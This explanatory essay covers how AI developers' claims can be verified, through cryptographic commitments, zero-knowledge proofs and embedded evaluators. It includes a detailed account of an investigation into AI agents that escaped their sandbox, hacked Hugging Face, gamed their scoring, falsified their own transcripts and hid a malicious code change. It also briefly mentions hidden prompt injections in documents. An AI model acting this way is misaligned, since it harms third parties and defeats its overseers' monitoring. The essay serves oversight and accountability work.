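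When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed list of the fingerprints of the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the software. For each proposal, it records the fingerprint of the original file. It strips out hidden content, such as instructions to award full marks written in white text on a white background, and records the fingerprint of the cleaned text and a list of what it found. The enclave scores the cleaned text and signs a dated record with all the fingerprints and the score. An appeal board can check this record against the published list without the applicant seeing the rules.

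An AI developer could use the same kind of list for its system prompt and safety filters. The grant design is only a proposal, with no measurements of speed or cost. It recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved fingerprints, because an agency that keeps its own list can approve whatever it likes. The same would be true of an AI developer.

### A proof without trusted hardware

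A zero-knowledge proof can show, without an enclave, that an answer came from the model the developer committed to. Suppose a toy model has two secret weights, 3 and 5. It multiplies them by two public inputs, 2 and 4, and adds the results, so its output is 3×2 + 5×4 = 26. The developer wants to prove that 26 is correct without revealing the weights. It has already committed to them using a scheme that lets people add commitments together and multiply them by known numbers without opening them. All arithmetic in the proof uses remainders after division by 101.

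1. The developer picks two random numbers as masks, say 40 and 60, and commits to them. It also runs the toy model on the masks: 40×2 + 60×4 = 320, which leaves a remainder of 17. It sends 17 to the auditor.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 10.
3. The developer multiplies each weight by 10 and adds the mask. This gives 70 and 110, or 70 and 9 after taking remainders, and it sends these to the auditor.
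4. The auditor combines the two commitments in the same way and confirms that the result opens to 70 and 9, so the developer must have used the committed weights.
5. The auditor runs the toy model on 70 and 9, which gives 176, with a remainder of 75. If the output really is 26, this should equal 10×26 + 17 = 277, which also leaves 75.

If the developer had claimed an output of 27, the last sum would have left 85 and the check would have failed. A dishonest developer could send a false number in the first step, but the check would then pass for only one of the 101 numbers the auditor might pick. The auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the output reveals, because any other pair of weights that gives 26 would have produced the same messages with some pair of masks.

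To prove an audit score, the developer would prove every answer this way and then prove how many were correct. A real model has billions of weights, so practical systems check random combinations of the sums instead of every sum. They use tables for the steps that aren't sums.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives two reasons why this is hard to do for a large language model. First, checking remainders can miss a false answer. In the toy example, a claimed output of 127 would pass because 127 and 26 leave the same remainder. A sound system therefore has to prove that no number in the calculation grows too large. Second, language models normally calculate with rounded fractions, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds them. A proof needs one exact answer, so the developer has to convert the model to whole numbers, which changes it slightly.

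### From ZkAudit to the systems of 2026

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applied these proofs to a whole audit, in a system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes fingerprints of its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted images, and get back the result with a proof. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect tampering with the data that happened before the developer published the fingerprint.

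According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving that it produced a given answer, because training takes so long and involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but for a challenge of only 512 tokens. Most of the recent progress has been on proving answers.

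| System | Model | Parameters | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass through the model | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | Under 2 billion | About 22 seconds, on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | Claimed |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 111 tokens per second | Yes |
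| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 44 tokens per second | No |

The zkLLM figure comes from *DiFR* (2025), which also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. Solberg avoids this by running the finished answer through the model once and proving every token together.

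The newest results deserve some caution. Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had solved a problem others thought impossible. noze points out that the company calls its figures alpha results, doesn't name its proof method and has released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test. FlashProve comes from an Anthropic technical report that has not been peer reviewed. Solberg's code is public, but his system leaks a little of the weights with every proof. He calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model, so he recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

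### The price of proving a test

Solberg puts the cost of proving one 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. For a test of 1,000 questions, each filling 4,096 tokens with its answer, the total would be:

- Cost: 1,000 × $0.064 = $64.
- Time: 1,000 × 92.5 seconds, or about 26 hours on one GPU.
- Checking: 1,000 × 19 seconds, or a little over 5 hours on one processor core.
- Storage: 1,000 × 135 megabytes, or about 135 gigabytes of proofs.

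Verifying models that reason at length takes more time and money. At 16,384 tokens per question, Solberg's time of 398 seconds implies about $275 and four and a half days on one GPU. FlashProve would be quicker for multiple-choice tests, because each of its proofs covers one output token by default and an answer can be a single letter. With 1,024 tokens per question, its published speed implies about 2.6 hours on one H100, or roughly $8 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. FlashProve would also keep the weights hidden.

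Cost is no longer a good reason to refuse to prove a test score. Proofs for the largest commercial models would cost more than Solberg's, by an amount nobody has published. But even a hundred times Solberg's price would be $6,400, a small part of the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most limited kind of frontier audit.

To prove that every answer to every customer came from the audited model, a developer would need dozens of times as many chips. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answers. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a commercial set-up needs to read the same text.

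The developer could instead prove a random sample of its answers. Suppose it commits to every answer, an outsider picks 1% of them, and the developer has to prove those. If it had secretly used another model for a tenth of its answers, each answer would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, and the chance of getting through 3,000 answers undetected would be about 5%. A large service would reach that number quickly. But in Song's own tests, proving took about 100 times as long as answering, so proving 1% of answers would roughly double the computing bill.

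*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking a random part of the computation behind each answer. The developer commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals a few chosen at random. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this took milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, which the developer of a closed model would not want to publish.

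### Limits of a valid proof

A valid proof may cover a slightly different model from the one customers use. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two newer models, his conversion changed scores on a standard knowledge test by at most 1.6 points, so ordinary benchmark scores would apply fairly well to the original model. Nobody has shown the same for rare and dangerous behaviour. The developer could remove the doubt by serving the whole-number version to customers, at some loss of quality.

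Song's system is meant to prove facts about the model as it actually runs. The developer can commit to hidden system prompts along with the weights, and the system then checks random parts of the computation, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. Song's full test took 450 seconds of GPU time for one reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

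A commitment also doesn't show that the committed model is any good. Song describes an attack by Gong and colleagues in which a company commits to a nominally huge model whose weights are mostly zeros or simple patterns. The company can then run the model with little compute and still produce valid proofs. This would cheat customers who pay for a large model, but it matters less to an auditor who has tested the committed weights, because the test score applies to those weights however they were made.

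Gaps remain because a proof covers only the calculation. It can establish that a model scored 95% on a test with a certain fingerprint, but not that the test was hard enough. Like an enclave, it can't reveal whether the developer runs another model elsewhere, for its own staff or for a government customer. It also can't show whether a change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt and removing a safety rule both change the fingerprint, so somebody has to decide which changes call for a new audit.

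### Why developers don't offer this

Anthropic comes closest to an exception among the leading developers. It built FlashProve, which Song lists as an open-source library, but the published test used a Meta model with public weights. Neither Song nor Solberg describes a version for Claude users. In November 2026 Song wrote that customers of closed models still can't verify which model, precision or hidden prompt a company has used.

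Developers rarely use mathematical proofs for this, mainly because the technology is immature. At zkLLM's speed in 2024, proving the results of a 1,000-question test would have taken more than nine days for a model with 13 billion parameters, even with one pass per question. The systems that make this practical are only months old, and most have had no independent review. Developers can reasonably wait before relying on them, though not for many years if progress continues at this rate.

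Immaturity is a weaker explanation for not using enclaves. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends enclaves when the parties are willing to trust hardware, and zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when they aren't. Adding an audit result to the public logs that Apple's and Meta's services already use would take some engineering, but no new research. The obstacle seems to be that no customer or regulator insists on it.

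The simplest measure, which needs almost no engineering, is for a developer to publish commitments to its weights and system prompt with every audit report and update them whenever either changes. Outsiders couldn't check the commitments immediately, but a court or regulator could do so later, and a mismatch would expose a developer that had lied. Evaluators complain that companies change models during and after tests, sometimes without telling them, which suggests that publishing such commitments isn't normal practice. Developers may dislike the idea because it would draw attention to every unannounced change, including those that save money. A large customer could overcome this commercial objection by requiring the commitments in its contract.

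## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After an incident, outside investigators mainly need the developer's records, because they have to establish what a model did, whereas auditors working before a release assess what it might do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

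OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help it investigate. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did this work and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They accepted no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They reached an agreement with the company on 29 July and started that evening, so both sides had to work out the data, the tools and many of the rules during the investigation.

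### Six days at OpenAI

The agreement contained seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.

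OpenAI originally planned one visit of two days. It later invited the investigators back twice, with more data or computing capacity each time.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Messages between agents | Analysis limit, in tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | All 1.2 million entries | 180 million |
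| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including most of those that mattered | All 1.2 million entries | 400 million |

A transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought. After the first visit, Wijk and colleagues warned OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the transcripts were. They proposed a much broader set of data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to put together.

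On the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, identified 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a fuller set, which let the investigators trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and link six more to a likely author.

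The extra transcripts changed the findings. On their third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They had thought it was a stage of some joint project. They also learned on that visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the two days OpenAI first planned would have missed both facts.

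### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered most or all of the rest.

Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which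 an agent alerted one.

The introduction to OpenAI's report describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. The outside account is more specific and less flattering. It shows hundreds of agents trying to fool the scoring system. The two accounts don't conflict, because OpenAI discusses cheating later in its report. But without the outside investigation, readers would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agents were trying to do.

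### Records that the agents could alter

Most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' software environments sometimes reset and erased what had just happened. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Every example the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they acknowledge they could have missed more skilful forgeries.

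The messages had a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited anything important, but couldn't rule it out.

A tamper-evident log would have settled part of this. Each new entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

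new fingerprint = fingerprint(new entry, previous fingerprint).

If someone deletes entry 400 from a log of 1,000 entries, every fingerprint from that point on will be wrong. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate them all, so the developer has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to somebody outside, such as METR. If METR received the thousandth fingerprint at noon, nobody could change any of the first 1,000 entries after that without being caught. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes and doesn't disclose the entries. Sending one every minute for a year would take about 17 megabytes.

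This protects entries only after the system has recorded them. If an agent logs a false command, the log will preserve it. The developer therefore also needs to record activity from a separate machine that the agents can add entries to but can't otherwise control. Such a machine would have kept a record of the activity that the resets erased. It could also have exposed the falsified commands by comparing what an agent claimed to run with what actually ran. The agents might still have broken into it, as they did with several systems that OpenAI had expected to keep them out.

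The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators used moments when an agent happened to see the real time to estimate the times in between. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known timestamps, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. This problem was avoidable, because logging software can record the time of every action with almost no overhead.

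Better logging would not have filled every gap. On 5 July, OpenAI took an earlier version of the message system offline after agents had compromised it. OpenAI preserved the old system's storage, but the replacement started empty. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before the switch and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between. If the preserved storage still contains the old messages, OpenAI could have closed some of this gap by sharing them.

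### Finding and reading the transcripts

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The investigators could not search its systems directly, so they had to ask for data and wait for OpenAI's staff to collect it. The staff found the first 285 or so transcripts by looking for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, but this method missed most of the agents involved. A fuller set came from a simple text search for the part of the system where agents had left their messages.

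With a search interface, the investigators could have run that search themselves on the first day. The developer's server would hold all the transcripts, return the number and text of the matches, and record each search. The interface would be a simpler version of the controlled one for white-box tests, because it returns text rather than the results of computations on the model. The developer would have to store its transcripts in one place before an incident, which is probably the hardest part.

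OpenAI has its own reason to do this. After the breach, it began expanding automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning, aiming to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. The monitors alert OpenAI's own security and research staff. Once a company has a system that processes all these transcripts, letting an outside investigator search them should require little extra engineering.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted a malicious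 change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description.

Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They still thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

A model from another developer would have reduced this conflict of interest. The investigators could have run an open model on OpenAI's servers, so that no transcripts left the company. A secure enclave would have been well suited to running a rival's closed model, with OpenAI's transcripts in place of the test questions. But a different model would still have made mistakes, and the investigators would have needed more time or more people to check its work properly.

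### A model that nobody could run

The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The company had stopped using the model on 25 July and moved the saved versions into restricted storage. This preserved the model, but OpenAI provided no safe way to run it.

Running the model could have strengthened the answer to the seventh question, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues argue from the transcripts that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. The investigators could have tested this directly by giving the same model a mixture of possible and impossible tasks and counting how often it tried to cheat on each kind. They could also have replayed a transcript up to the point where an agent found the messages, removed the messages, and watched what the model did next.

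OpenAI had good reason not to restart a model that had just broken out of its test environment. The safest way to run these experiments is on an isolated machine, with another program simulating the responses to the model's commands so that the model never touches a real system. This setup would take time to build, and a model that detected the fake responses might behave differently. It was probably unreasonable to expect such a setup in the first weeks after the breach, but these difficulties are a weaker reason to refuse a follow-up visit some months later.

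### Who decided what the public could read

Wijk and colleagues' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used, how often the agents' environments reset, and how much computing power the agents had.

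The investigators were positive about the arrangement overall. They thanked OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. This helps readers, who can't judge the importance of passages they haven't seen.

However, the investigators say in a footnote that METR's dependence on good working relationships with companies affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, as did the possibility that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say they still stand by their substantive claims.

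Both statements can be true. The opening statement covers what OpenAI removed, but not what the investigators may have softened or decided not to contest. The investigators also hoped to be invited again when they praised OpenAI. The report describes its own weaknesses at length and contains much that is embarrassing for OpenAI, so it doesn't read like a whitewash. But an outsider can't tell how a less dependent investigator would have written it.

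The contract could list in advance the only acceptable reasons for a redaction, such as unpatched security flaws, the names of third parties and specified training methods. It could also require the developer to label each redaction with its reason, set a deadline for the developer's review, and name someone to settle disputes. The investigators would then have to ask for fewer favours while drafting. These rules might also have shortened OpenAI's review, in which it sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August.

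No redaction rules would stop investigators from worrying about whether they will be invited back. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator to have editorial independence and access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's goodwill to investigate a crash.

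### Questions outside the agreement

The terms also excluded some of the most important questions about the company. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an internal system to communicate and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of that system. It made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The activity that led to the breach began on 8 July.

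These facts come from OpenAI's report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also didn't see the report before OpenAI published it. So readers have no independent check on OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

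The day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list included whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Six days was reasonable for a narrower investigation.

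Better logs or search tools would not have widened the investigation's scope, because OpenAI had to consent to each question. It had no legal duty to consent. Goyal and colleagues write that the breach didn't even trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law.

### METR's later work at Anthropic

Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. After the Hugging Face breach, it reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September it disclosed a fourth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the company had overlooked a set of test sessions in its first review. Like OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, this oversight shows that a company can unintentionally give an incomplete picture, so investigators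 need to search beyond what it selects.

METR's agreement to investigate these incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet, so only the terms can be compared. They are much better than OpenAI's on both time and scope. It's unclear from the published summary who will have the final say over redactions.

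A separate METR study of Anthropic suggests that this will matter. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about its estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

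Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research. He added that the study was separate from Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company. His argument is fairly strong for a study of what makes AI research faster. It would justify less secrecy in a report on a break-in, where the public mostly needs to know what the models did and why nobody stopped them.

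## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's. Investigators from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI and had to ask the staff for each batch of records. Embedded evaluators should be able to examine records themselves, and to see how a company makes decisions as well as what its models do. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need this depth of access. Without it, they may soon struggle to verify a developer's claims that it can control its models.

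On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its pledge on evaluators. Amodei wanted every leading developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to an outside team, such as one from METR, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other companies did. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. According to Reuters, he also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

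Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but that they and the companies should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies could protect sensitive information.

Both pledges left a lot to negotiate. "Employee-like access" could describe many different contracts, because a company's lawyers, security engineers and researchers have access to very different things.

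### Accenture as the first embedded evaluator

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises "access comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators can watch models in training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to staff. Faculty will assess alignment, test safeguards and try to make models misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges that there are "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

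There was also "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly because it was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this as money for building capacity in the field and Accenture as money for AI safety, so it isn't a budget for examining Anthropic.

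Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. If Faculty published a damaging report about Claude, another part of Accenture might find Claude harder to sell.

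NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment and that Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which don't mention the conflict. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report", which makes independence and transparency critical. He is right, but his statement doesn't explain how Accenture will keep its sales staff from influencing its evaluators.

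One argument for choosing Accenture anyway is that it could survive losing the evaluation contract, whereas a small firm with one large client might not. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture can also hire quickly, and Faculty has tested models for several leading developers. But losing Anthropic's goodwill would hurt the managers who run the joint business group far more than Accenture as a whole.

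The deal isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying it will work with other evaluators and Accenture with other developers. A second evaluator without commercial ties could check some of Faculty's conclusions.

### The dispute over publication

Three weeks after the pledges, both companies were still trying to keep much of the control they had offered to give up. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would carry information to rivals. One of the two said the talks also covered having company employees observe the evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators embedded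 at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

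OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

OpenAI's distinction is real but may make little practical difference, because a company that alone decides what is confidential can remove an unwelcome finding without rejecting the report. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Another person who knew of past dealings said that trade secrets often overlap with evidence about risk. For example, competitors would value knowing how much computing power went into a new model, but that information also helps outsiders judge how capable the model may be.

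Observers would make it harder for evaluators to take secrets, but they would also learn what the evaluators were looking for and hear what employees told the evaluators. A ban on evaluators working at two developers would be easier to justify if it applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. METR has since made agreements with both, so neither company can have insisted on an organisation-wide ban.

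### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their "reasoned conclusions".

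The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

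Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Narrow investigations: the evaluator studies a defined question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Broader information: the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge.
- Employee-like access: the evaluator has similar publication rights but sees much more. Only METR is in this tier.

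SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Starting a new relationship with a small task makes sense, but the prospect of expanded rights gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic during the review. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by saying in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier.

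METR's new publication rights are a clear improvement. On 20 October it published a review it had agreed to before the announcement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers have to take the reviewers' word for this.

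The right to redact could still cause problems, as it did in METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, from which Anthropic removed some of the most important findings. An earlier METR review shows a better way to handle redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions connected with Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR pointed out that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

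### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main terms:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.
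- Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to do a longer study with broader access in early 2027.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and find faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

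OpenAI says the assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems among these resources. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September.

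Goodfire's work is technically the most ambitious, because it requires white-box access to closed models. But an organisation that mainly helps a developer fix its models is closer to a contractor than to an auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Several researchers said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that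 OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's pledge.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is a fair defence of starting with pilots, and the four projects cover important questions, but the evaluators' access is still not like an employee's. An OpenAI researcher would find the job very difficult without Slack or most colleagues' knowledge. On the published terms, METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much closer to what both chief executives promised.

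### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents matter and which problems the official reports leave out. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with staff the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more people.

Apollo also can't publish something just because an employee said it. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety test before giving its staff a new model. Apollo could look for records that establish this independently, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and give Apollo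 some leverage. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to reveal what it heard, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the engineer.

CNBC (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

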